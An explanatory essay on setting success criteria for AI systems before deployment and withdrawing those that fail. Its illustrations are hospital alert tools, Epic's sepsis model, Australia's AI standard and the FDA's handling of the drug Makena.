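# Setting success criteria for AI systems in advance and withdrawing those that fail

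## What does it mean to set success criteria in advance and withdraw what fails?

A success criterion for an AI system is a measurable statement of what the system must achieve, in which setting, by when, and compared with what. It is pre-specified if someone fixed it in writing before anyone knew the results it would be used to judge. Some researchers and policymakers argue that whoever deploys an AI system should begin with such a statement, test the system against it, and stop using the system if it fails. They count a system as failing if it does harm or does not deliver what its supplier promised.

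Regulators have long treated new medicines in roughly this way, and health researchers have proposed something similar for AI. In *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*, Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021) drew on 41 papers about evaluating medical AI. They wanted developers to define the clinical outcomes before building anything, preferably in public, so that nobody could later substitute more convenient ones. They also wanted a clear definition of how far performance may drop before it counts as "failure", and a plan for taking the system out of service. They conceded that all this might be more than developers could reasonably manage without public money.

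### An invented example: the hospital alert tool

A hypothetical hospital buys a tool that reads patients' pulse, blood pressure and other signs and alerts a nurse when a patient seems about to deteriorate dangerously. Before turning the tool on, the hospital writes down a rule. The tool must detect at least 80% of deteriorating patients, with no more than three false alarms per correct one, judged after six months of use in that hospital. If it fails, the hospital switches it off within 30 days.

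The tool's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of non-cases for which it correctly raises no alarm, is 90%. Suppose 1,000 patients pass through in the six months and 40 of them deteriorate. The tool detects 32 of the 40 and raises false alarms for 96 of the other 960. That is exactly three false alarms per correct alert, so the tool just passes.

In a ward where only 20 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the same tool catches 16 of them and raises 98 false alarms, or about six per correct alert. It fails there, although its sensitivity and specificity are the same as before.

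Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the formula behind this result. Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition:

share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At a prevalence of 4%, the invented tool's alerts are correct 25% of the time, and at 2%, only 14% of the time. At this sensitivity and specificity, 4% is the lowest prevalence at which it can pass. To pass in the 2% ward while still catching 80% of cases, it would need a specificity of about 95%. Real hospitals fall both above and below 4%. *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration* cites an estimate that 3–9% of patients deteriorate during a hospital stay.

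The effect can be much larger. Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe an 18-year-old blood donor who tested positive for HIV on a test with almost 100% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. Only about one in 5,000 women like her carried the virus at the time, so her chance of having it was around 4%.

A limit of three false alarms per correct one is strict compared with how real tools perform. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, a machine-learning alert model caught 51.8% of cases at its moderate-risk setting, and 9% of its alerts were correct, or about ten false alarms for each correct one. Studies count alerts and patients differently, so the comparison is rough.

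### The parts of a criterion

A complete criterion has seven parts, and the hospital's rule contains only five of them.

| Part | In the hospital's rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of deteriorating patients detected; false alarms per correct alert |
| Threshold | At least 80%; at most three |
| Population and setting | The patients of that hospital |
| Comparator | None |
| Deadline | Six months after the start |
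| Person who judges | None |
| Consequence of failing | The hospital switches the tool off within 30 days |

The measure needs a rule for counting, or two people will get different answers from the same data. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a machine-learning alert tool for 90 days in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia, without showing its alerts to staff. When they counted by admission, 12% of the admissions with alerts had a correct one, or about seven false alarms for each correct one. When they counted by alert, 4% were correct, or about 24 false alarms for each correct one. A supplier could truthfully quote either figure. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* lists what a full specification contains, including the denominator, who is eligible, the time window for the outcome, the data source and the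 rules for auditing.

If there is no threshold, the measure produces a number and no verdict. A hospital that had only promised to track false alarms could call three per correct alert a success, and could say the same of six. (Why 80% and not 70% is a separate question, and mostly one about how much a missed patient matters compared with a wasted visit.)

When a criterion names no population or setting, as in the case of the 2% ward, the supplier can point to a pass somewhere else. The governance committee described in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* addresses this by testing every model, including purchased ones, on the health system's own data.

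Leaving out the comparator is easy to do and can be expensive. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six warning scores across 362,926 patient encounters. One machine-learning tool did best, but NEWS, which a nurse can work out without a computer, beat the other two AI tools. A hospital that judged either of those two on its own might never have learned that it was paying for a tool that performed worse than NEWS.

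A fixed threshold and a comparison with existing methods can also lead to different decisions. The tool in Philadelphia caught 73% of the emergencies, which would miss an 80% threshold. But the unit's older automated tool caught 39% of them, and the staff's twice-daily risk meetings caught 23%. Switching off the new tool for missing the threshold would have left the unit with much worse alternatives. A careful criterion therefore includes both a threshold and a comparison, and specifies which takes priority if they conflict.

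Without a deadline, the supplier can always ask for time to make one more update while the system stays in use. The deadline has to leave enough time to gather evidence, since six months may bring too few cases to tell a rate of 80% from one of 70%.

Someone also has to judge the system, and the supplier and the manager who signed the contract are both poor choices. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends an oversight body inside the hospital, with clinical, data-science and legal members. It approves the intended use, the eligible patients and the monitoring metrics before deployment. Suppliers may provide documents and updates, but the hospital keeps its own record of which version is running. The invented hospital could fill its gap by giving the job to such a committee.

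A measurement becomes a rule when failing it has a set consequence, and a vague verb such as "may" can make that consequence optional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safety framework of one developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The developer's limit for deployment is that its system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. But it also wrote that the expected benefits of deployment may outweigh the risks a test identifies, and that in a dangerous case it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". It gave no threshold for either judgement, so a reader cannot work out what happens if the system answers 2 in 20.

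### Benefit and safety

A benefit criterion tests whether a system does what its supplier promised, and a safety criterion tests whether it avoids unacceptable harm. The developer's limit on restricted answers is purely a safety criterion, so a useless model could meet it. In the hospital's rule, the 80% is a benefit criterion, but the limit on false alarms is harder to classify. Romero-Brufau and colleagues treat false alarms as a burden because each one takes up staff time, but they also warn of alarm fatigue, when staff stop responding to alerts, which endangers patients. A clearer safety criterion would be that cardiac arrests must not rise among patients the tool did not flag.

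A hospital needs both kinds, because it can usually improve one figure by worsening the other. A tool that never raised an alert would have no false alerts, but it would miss every deteriorating patient. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports a less extreme example from a live hospital. Only 16% of alerts from NEWS2, the updated version of the nurse's score, were correct, compared with 60% of those from a new statistical model, but NEWS2 found more of the patients who were deteriorating. Nobody can say which tool is better until someone decides how many missed patients are acceptable.

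Even the 80% is only a proxy for the benefit the hospital is paying for. Detecting deterioration helps only if a nurse comes and the patient does better as a result, so the invented tool could meet its criterion without saving anyone. Romero-Brufau and colleagues distinguish checking an alert tool's accuracy before adoption from checking afterwards whether its use improves patients' outcomes.

### When the criterion acts

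A criterion can decide whether a system goes into use. The hospital could first run its tool silently, as the Philadelphia team did. That team set its tool to alert at a level that caught 80% of emergencies in records from 2021 and 2022, but on live patients it caught 73%. Such a gap does little harm at this stage because no nurse relies on the tool yet. However, a silent run cannot show how staff respond to the alerts.

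The hospital's actual rule gives the tool conditional permission to go live, and the tool stays in use only if it meets the criteria within six months. The evidence is better because it comes from real use, but in the meantime patients bear the risk and staff get used to having the tool.

A hospital may also remove a system years later, even if it passed every earlier check. Morley and colleagues point out that patient populations, data quality and clinical practice change, and that some systems keep changing as they learn from new data. They say the hospital should carry out its removal plan if the system starts failing, endangers patients or consistently underperforms, or if technical support ends, for instance because the supplier has gone out of business.

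The verdict at any of these points can have more than two outcomes. *AEGIS* describes a governance scheme for medical AI models that their developers keep updating. In a trial on sepsis prediction, the scheme used preset minimum performance levels and a fixed reference level to sort successive versions of the model into approval, conditional approval, clinical review and rejection.

A weakness of ordinary removal is that the system keeps running until somebody shows that it has failed and then acts. A sunset clause reverses this by ending permission on a set date unless somebody renews it. *AI and the UK Public Sector* (2026), by the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, proposes that Parliament and regulators could impose such clauses on any public-sector AI that poses a high risk to human rights, partly to stop unsuitable systems from becoming entrenched. Morley and colleagues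 suggest sunset clauses only where nobody can find a way to monitor a system that keeps changing. Such a system would get a short licence and then go back to the validation stage.

A sunset clause sets only a deadline and what happens by default when it passes. If reviewers have no threshold to apply, they can renew a bad system out of habit or drop a good one arbitrarily. Open Rights Group partly addresses this by separately proposing periodic audits against "predetermined yardsticks".

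### Benchmark scores and monitoring

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which anyone can score and compare models. A benchmark score provides a measure but leaves out most other parts of a success criterion, including where the system will be used, the deadline and the consequence of failure. It therefore can't settle whether a system is good enough, though people often present it as if it could. The measure itself may also be weak. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area that affects whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adds that few benchmarks, if any, have been through the checks that social scientists use for this purpose, although scores influence decisions about adoption. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment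 Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that benchmark scores look rigorous but may be of little use for predicting where a particular deployment will fail.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two made-up alert tools, Red and Blue. On the C-statistic, a common summary of how well a tool ranks sick patients above well ones, Red scores 0.93 and Blue 0.88. At the settings they discuss, Red catches 85% of cases with about eight false alarms per correct one, and Blue catches 70% with about two. Red would exceed the invented hospital's limit on false alarms, and Blue would miss its requirement to catch 80% of cases. Both would therefore fail, which nobody could have told from the two C-statistics. A benchmark score can still serve as the measure inside a criterion, as in the developer's 1-in-20 limit, provided that somebody specifies the rest of the criterion.

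Monitoring has a different weakness. It takes place in the right setting and continues for as long as the system runs, but it may not lead to any action. If the invented hospital had no rule requiring it to act, it could watch a dashboard show six false alarms per correct alert for three years and change nothing. Methods for monitoring are also unsettled. NIST, the US standards institute, held three workshops on monitoring AI after deployment and heard repeated calls for more guidance on how to do it (NIST, 2026). Still, a criterion applied after deployment cannot work without monitoring to collect the numbers.

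### Australia's Statement 12

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) is an attempt to make federal agencies say what success means. It lists practices in 42 statements and uses the word "criteria" for all 148 numbered items under them, whether or not they concern success.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 12*, "Define success criteria", requires agencies to identify, assess and select metrics appropriate to the system. The guidance warns against relying on a single metric and lists measures of both benefit, such as productivity and social outcomes, and safety, such as the likelihood of harmful outputs. It also covers trade-offs between metrics, including whether a missed case or a false alarm would do more damage. This exercise would be useful for the invented hospital and would probably lead it to the two measures in its rule.

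Statement 12 would not lead the hospital to the rest of the rule, because it contains no threshold, deadline or consequence. Weaker forms of some of these appear elsewhere in the standard. Agencies must set assessment criteria for the model, but quality thresholds and comparison with human error rates appear only in the explanatory notes, which are not mandatory. Agencies must also monitor performance against pre-defined metrics and, when they retire a system, plan the shutdown. But the standard does not require them to shut a system down when it misses a metric, and the Digital Transformation Agency only recommends a mechanism for reverting to the last stable version after a failure.

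Statement 12 also includes a recommendation to re-evaluate the choice of metrics over the system's life, which is sensible when a metric turns out to be a bad one. But it has no rule against changing the metric after seeing the results, which Morley and colleagues wanted to prevent by having developers commit in public. The word "must" also has limited force because the government's AI policy strongly recommends that agencies adopt the standard but does not require it, according to ACS (2025), the professional association for Australia's technology sector.

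## Why fix the criteria before deployment?

Writing a complete success criterion takes effort, and a public agency or a hospital could instead switch the system on and deal with problems as they come up. Researchers have given five main reasons for setting the criteria first, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Many deployed systems do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who debate the ethics of AI usually assume the products work. Auditors of AI hiring tools, for example, check whether a tool selects enough applicants from protected groups, but they rarely mention whether anyone has validated its predictions. People will disagree about how to weigh a working product's benefits against its harms, but a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh and should not be on the market. Evaluators should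 therefore ask first whether a product works, which is often the easier question to answer with data.

They drew their evidence from a database of more than 800 incidents that journalists had helped compile, keeping 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology sold as AI or as data-driven had failed and done harm. Some of the systems were built for impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others were badly engineered. Idaho, for example, built a formula to set benefits for people with disabilities after discarding two-thirds of its records because of errors. Other systems broke down when conditions changed after deployment, and some products never did what the seller claimed. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) reprinted this classification in its chapter on malfunctions.

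Raji and colleagues chose their 283 cases because they were failures, so the cases can't be used to estimate what share of deployed systems fail. The paper opens by claiming that deployed systems "often do not work", but it gives no total number of systems to compare the failures with. The cases also predate the release of ChatGPT and are poor evidence about current general-purpose models. Asking first whether a system works is little help when the system is dangerous because it works well. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of such systems "extremely premature", a judgement that is harder to defend now.

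They also admit they have no exact definition of "working". A product might meet its supplier's specification and still not solve the buyer's problem, which is roughly what happened with a widely used tool for predicting sepsis.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that computes a sepsis score for each hospital patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. (The AUC is the C-statistic under another name. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.)

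Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on past records from the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63.

At the alert setting they used, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It correctly flagged the other 843, with about seven false alarms for each. The invented hospital would have switched the tool off on both counts. Only 183 of the 843 correct alerts were for patients whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

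In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had counted whatever hospitals billed as sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs, so the model could score well partly by detecting that doctors were already treating the patient. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but in his view its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

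Later studies mostly support the Michigan result, which came from a single health system and so might have been unusual. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies of the model and got an AUC of 0.65, with individual sites between 0.54 and 0.72. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments, where it caught 14.7% of cases with a median warning time of zero minutes.

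Epic released a new version of the model but did not withdraw the old one. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company began work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. It released the new version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version was better at every site and every setting. But at a setting that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100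 organisations were still using the old one.

One trial's results don't fit this account. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to usual sepsis care or to usual care plus an automated sepsis flag and a message to a pharmacist. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* identifies the flagging tool as Epic's, and the trial ran in 2019, so it used the old version. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the group with the flag and 3.0 hours with usual care. Patients in the group with the flag also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for usual care.

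This was a single emergency department, and the pharmacist's message may account for much of the benefit. Still, a tool with a poor AUC was part of a package that seems to have helped patients. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that many automated decision systems are designed to solve prediction problems, whereas a hospital is paying for an intervention. A hospital would probably have rejected Epic's model if it had required an AUC of 0.75 on its own patients, but might have kept it if it had required faster antibiotics.

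### Who should have to prove it?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine systems that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then base decisions on the predictions, such as COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They identify seven recurring flaws that they think better technology will not easily fix. They conclude that people should treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids these flaws. *AI cannot predict the future*, a summary of the work, offers a rubric of 27 questions that developers can answer themselves or activists can put to them.

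The argument for putting the burden on the developer is that the developer earns money from the system and knows things about it that outsiders cannot find out. When Idaho cut people's disability benefits, the American Civil Liberties Union asked how the state had calculated them. The state replied that the formula was a trade secret, and it took a class action to get it disclosed. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study of the US medicines regulator by a research organisation critical of the technology industry, adds that the people a system is used on often did not buy it and may be unable to opt out.

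Wang and colleagues have varied the strength of the claim. In a February 2023 draft, they called the practice presumptively illegitimate. In the abstract of the journal version, they wrote instead that its problems "cause it to fail on its own terms", and they cited a review of 387 reports, articles and other sources. Calling a system illegitimate by default leaves the developer to prove otherwise, but anyone who says it fails on its own terms has to show that it does.

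The Epic case also complicates the premise about knowledge. Epic knew how it had built the model, but each hospital had its own patients' records and could have compared the model's scores with what happened to those patients. Michigan's data ran only to October 2019, so a hospital there could have made that comparison well before the study appeared in 2021. Hospitals arguably deserve a share of the burden.

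Epic produced evidence, an AUC from three sites, but putting the burden of proof on the supplier achieves little if the supplier can also choose what counts as proof. The burden also falls only on new systems and not on existing practice, even though a careless human process may be worse. Patients lose out if paperwork delays a good tool.

### Criteria chosen after the results

Medical researchers have long known that a trial can look successful if they choose the measure of success after seeing the results. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one looks like an improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reporting that outcome as if it had been the goal all along is called outcome switching. Readers can't detect it from the published figures, because the arithmetic for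 that outcome is correct.

Preregistration is the usual remedy. Before seeing the data, researchers deposit a dated plan in a public registry, naming the primary endpoint and how they will analyse it. Anyone can later compare the paper with the plan. Patel and colleagues registered their review of Epic's tools, with the AUC as the primary endpoint. The protection was weaker than it would be for a new trial, because they were pooling studies that went back to 2020 and many of the results were already public.

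AI suppliers and buyers have at least as much room to choose. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model and got an AUC of 0.86 when it scored each hospitalisation once and 0.62 when it scored every prediction separately. Both figures are correct, as both were for the alert tool in Philadelphia.

Thresholds are just as easy to dispute after a test. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's facial recognition service, using the default setting, and the service wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. Raji and colleagues point out that Amazon's own promotional material had used 80% or 85%, and that at least one police client said it hadn't known to change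 the default. Amazon may have been right about the proper setting, but nobody had written it into a criterion beforehand, so the test could not settle whether the service was accurate enough.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic made a similar reply to the Michigan study, saying the researchers had set the alert threshold too low. This is a fair response to the complaint about false alarms, but it doesn't address the missed cases, because a higher threshold would have raised the share missed above 67%, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

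This is the best of the five arguments because it doesn't depend on how often AI fails or who is to blame. Its weakness is that people can fix the wrong measure in advance. Epic told Becker's that the consensus definition of sepsis did not exist when it developed its first model, and a rule against ever changing the measure would have held the company to a worse one. But the definition appeared in 2016, two years before the model's release, which left time to test against it. A sensible version of the rule allows changes if someone dates them, explains them and makes them before seeing the results they will affect. Even this version only prevents a supplier from switching measures after seeing the results, and the supplier can still choose a flattering measure at the start.

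### Evidence that firms would not otherwise produce

The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator made companies find out. The AI Now Institute builds on this argument. A US drug company cannot market a medicine until it has shown the regulator that the medicine is safe and effective, so it pays for studies that it would otherwise have little reason to run. The results help doctors, insurers and other researchers as well as the regulator. On this view, the test filters out bad products and also creates knowledge that the market would not have paid for.

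AI Now Institute thinks regulators have much more power before a product goes on sale, because the company still wants something from them and has every reason to cooperate. Once the product is on sale, regulators rely on fines, which are currently small enough for the largest AI companies to budget for. The institute contrasts regulation before sale with red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Companies generally choose their own red-teaming methods and metrics, and the testers look for risks without checking whether the product is useful.

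Without such a gate, commercial incentives can favour adoption, as Epic's do. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* relays a finding by the health news outlet STAT that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. The grants continue, and Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic’s 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* mentions one of $755,000. The programme rewards hospitals for adopting Epic's recommended practices and latest features. A hospital that tests a tool and then declines to use it helps every other hospital, but may end up with less money.

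The historical claim is hard to test because medical science and statistics also advanced during the twentieth century, and some of the knowledge would presumably have come anyway. Pre-deployment review produces only the evidence that the regulator asks for, and many AI medical devices have passed it with little evidence. AI Now Institute concedes that the American system has hampered competition and that the regulator depends on fees from the companies it reviews. It also expects the approach to work better for finished applications than for the base models underneath them. I still expect pre-deployment review to produce more evidence than Epic's grants did.

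### Leaving before it becomes expensive

An organisation that has spent years and millions on a system finds it hard to admit that the system has failed. The money is already gone and should not affect the decision, but the people who approved the spending have their reputations to protect. If they write down the conditions for stopping before they start, they make the decision when little has been spent and stopping would embarrass no one.

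Raji and colleagues give several examples of organisations that carried on with failing systems. New York's transit authority ran a facial recognition pilot with a reported error rate of 100% and went ahead with the programme. Indiana signed a $1.4 billion contract to automate its welfare system, and the governor persisted with it even though denials of applications rose by 54%. The cancer centre MD Anderson cancelled its contracts for IBM's Watson only after years of work and $62 million in spending had produced no results.

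Dependence on a deployed system builds up along with its cost. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to run both versions of Epic's model silently, which would have been the cleanest comparison. But the hospitals already depended on the models for patient care, so the best time for that test had passed.

None of these examples compares an organisation that had written withdrawal criteria with one that did not, so they are better evidence of the problem than of the remedy. A governor who ignores a 54% rise in denials might also ignore criteria written two years earlier. Written criteria therefore still need someone independent to judge whether the system has failed them, or a contract that stops payment if it has.

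### Could liability and competition do the job more cheaply?

The main rival view is that people should be free to deploy AI systems and that courts, customers and experience will deal with the bad ones. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, quoted by AI Now Institute, call licensing and prior approval for AI a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". The economic case is serious. A compulsory test costs every supplier money, including those with good systems, while a lawsuit or a lost customer costs only the supplier whose product failed. Real use also reveals problems that no test would have found, and software is much easier to fix than a drug.

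The law already provides some of the tools. Raji and colleagues explain that the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against misleading product claims without showing that the seller meant to deceive.

The history of Epic's model partly supports this view. Researchers published poor results for it, the press covered them, and Epic released a better version. The medicines regulator has since cleared a competing sepsis tool from Bayesian Health, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. But four years passed between Epic's first version and its replacement, and many hospitals kept using the old one for at least three more years.

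Correcting failures after deployment is good enough mainly when people can see the harm, trace it to the system and undo it. ScaleFactor, a start-up in Raji and colleagues' collection, sold software it said could replace a small business's accountants. Customers received books full of errors, knew who had sent them, and hired accountants again. A compulsory trial of accounting software would probably have cost more than it saved.

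Missed cases of sepsis are much harder to notice than false alarms. Doctors see false alarms in ordinary use, and STAT reports that they ignored Epic's alerts or that hospitals turned them off. But they don't notice when an alert fails to come, because a patient the model missed looks like any other patient whose sepsis was hard to spot. It took a study of 38,455 hospitalisations to count the missed cases.

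Even when people can see the harm, they may not be able to trace its cause or switch to another company. A tenant-screening tool wrongly reported that Davone Jackson had an arrest record, and he lost his chance of low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. Landlords choose the screening company, so competition between these companies did not help him. He could in principle sue, but AI Now Institute considers the need to prove that an AI system caused a particular harm a significant barrier.

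Some harm also remains after an error is corrected. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Compensation might have made up for the money he lost, but not for the two years, and it cannot help a patient who has died of sepsis.

The case for fixing criteria in advance is strongest for hospitals, benefits agencies, the police and others whose mistakes harm people who cannot see, prove or reverse them. It is weak when the person who buys a product is also the one harmed when it fails, and can easily switch to another.

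The two approaches can also work together. The AI Now Institute notes that enforcement agencies can later use the records companies keep for a regulator. A hospital seeking a refund has a much easier case if the supplier promised in writing that its system would detect 80% of sepsis cases than if it promised better care.

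## How do medicines regulators set the test in advance and remove drugs that fail?

People who want AI systems to face a test set in advance often point to medicines, because a drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell its product. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It has strict rules for setting the test but much looser ones for what happens after a drug fails. One recent removal took years, and another took weeks.

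### The steps before approval

Companies usually test a new drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 involves a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, and is mainly for finding a safe dose. In Phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take the drug and researchers look for signs that it works. Phase 3 trials are larger and provide most of the evidence for the regulator's decision. Researchers normally assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparator, which may be a placebo or an existing treatment. They also try to blind the trial, so that neither the patients nor their doctors know which treatment each patient is getting.

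One example is a large trial, from 2009 to 2018, of Makena, a weekly hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had a premature baby. The trial's sponsors entered it in a public registry and developed its protocol, or detailed plan, in consultation with the FDA. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) lists the two primary endpoints as the share of women who gave birth before 35 weeks and an index of deaths and serious complications among the newborns.

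The sponsors then worked out how many women they needed. They assumed that 30% of women on placebo would give birth before 35 weeks and that Makena would reduce this to 21%. With about 1,700 women, the trial would have a 98% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a reduction that large.

An analysis plan covered how to handle missing data and which subgroups to examine, such as women of different races or in different countries. Statisticians are supposed to finish such a plan before unblinding, when they learn which patients received the drug.

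The trial therefore had a comparator and an outside judge, which the invented hospital's rule lacked. But nobody had decided in advance what would happen to Makena if it failed the trial.

When a company applies for approval, FDA statisticians examine its data, and the agency may ask a panel of outside advisers to vote. The agency normally wants two large, late-stage trials that show a clear benefit, according to Fortune's *ALS drug will be pulled from US market after study showed* (2024). The law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works but sets no numerical threshold for approval, even though a trial can have an exact one. In a 2022 FDA meeting transcript, Billy Dunn, then head of the agency's neuroscience office, tells advisers that the "substantial evidence" standard is qualitative and that its definition does not mention statistical significance.

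After approval, the company must keep reporting side effects. Gaffney (2024) explains in *How a failed ALS drug provides a blueprint for the FDA* that the FDA can order further studies only in limited circumstances. The main ones are a known or suspected serious risk and approval based on early evidence.

### What does a significant result show?

A trial usually succeeds if the difference between the groups on the primary endpoint is statistically significant. By convention, this means a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the drug did nothing. Half of those flukes would make the drug look harmful, so a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to work.

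The chance that a drug that passes its trial actually works also depends on how many of the drugs tested work, just as the share of correct alerts depends on how many patients deteriorate. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, of which ten work, in trials with 80% power. Eight of the ten pass, and so do about two of the 90 useless drugs, so a drug that passes has about an 80% chance of working, not 97.5%.

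If the regulator asks for a second trial of each drug, about six of the ten working drugs pass both (10 × 0.8²), and on average only 0.06 useless drugs do (90 × 0.025²). The second trial removes nearly all the useless drugs that passed the first by chance, but it also rejects about two more that work.

A statistically significant result also doesn't show that the effect is large enough to matter. A very large trial can detect an improvement too small for any patient to notice. If the endpoint is a poor proxy for what patients care about, a drug can improve it without helping them.

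A failed trial doesn't prove that a drug is useless. In the large Makena trial, 11.0% of women on the drug and 11.5% of those on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.71 to 1.26, so the data were compatible with anything from a 29% reduction in risk to a 26% increase. One of the FDA's advisers said the evidence was "basically back to square zero". Because the company bears the burden of proof, the regulator can treat a drug with no demonstrated effect much like one that doesn't work.

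### Accelerated approval and Makena

For serious conditions without good treatments, the FDA can grant accelerated approval. The company first shows an effect on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit. The FDA may withdraw the drug if that trial fails, but Gaffney points out that it does not require companies to do so themselves. Gaffney also notes that US law allows approval under the name "conditional approval" only for animal drugs, although accelerated approval looks similar.

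Makena's approval depended mainly on a trial of 463 women. *Prevention of recurrent preterm delivery by 17 alpha-hydroxyprogesterone caproate* (2003) reports that 36.3% of the women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% on placebo. That is a large effect, but premature birth was a substitute measure for the babies' health, and the trial was too small to show whether Makena made babies healthier. The FDA granted accelerated approval in February 2011 and required the company to complete a larger trial.

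The larger trial was slow. Many American doctors already treated the drug as standard care, and women who joined the trial had a one-in-three chance of getting a placebo. Probably for this reason, fewer than a quarter of the 1,708 participants were in the United States, while 60% were in Russia and Ukraine. When the results came out in 2019, Makena had failed on both primary endpoints. Among the newborns, 5.6% in the Makena group died or had a serious complication, compared with 5.0% in the placebo group.

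The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The drug's owner asked for a hearing, which did not take place until October 2022, and another company, Covis, bought the owner in the meantime. Covis agreed at the hearing that the trial had not verified any benefit to babies, and the advisers voted 15–0 that it had not. The criterion had worked in that everyone accepted the verdict, but Covis still wanted to keep selling the drug.

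Covis argued that the women in the confirmatory trial had been at lower risk than those in the 2003 trial. It picked out 87 higher-risk women, about 5% of the total, and reported a benefit for them on a new measure, the time from joining the trial to giving birth, capped at 35 weeks of pregnancy. The FDA's drug centre objected that this measure counted miscarriages and stillbirths the same as live births. The centre had also found no benefit in any of the subgroups in the original plan. Covis described its own analysis as "hypothesis generating". Anyone could see from the original plan that Covis had chosen the new measure and the 87 women after the results were known.

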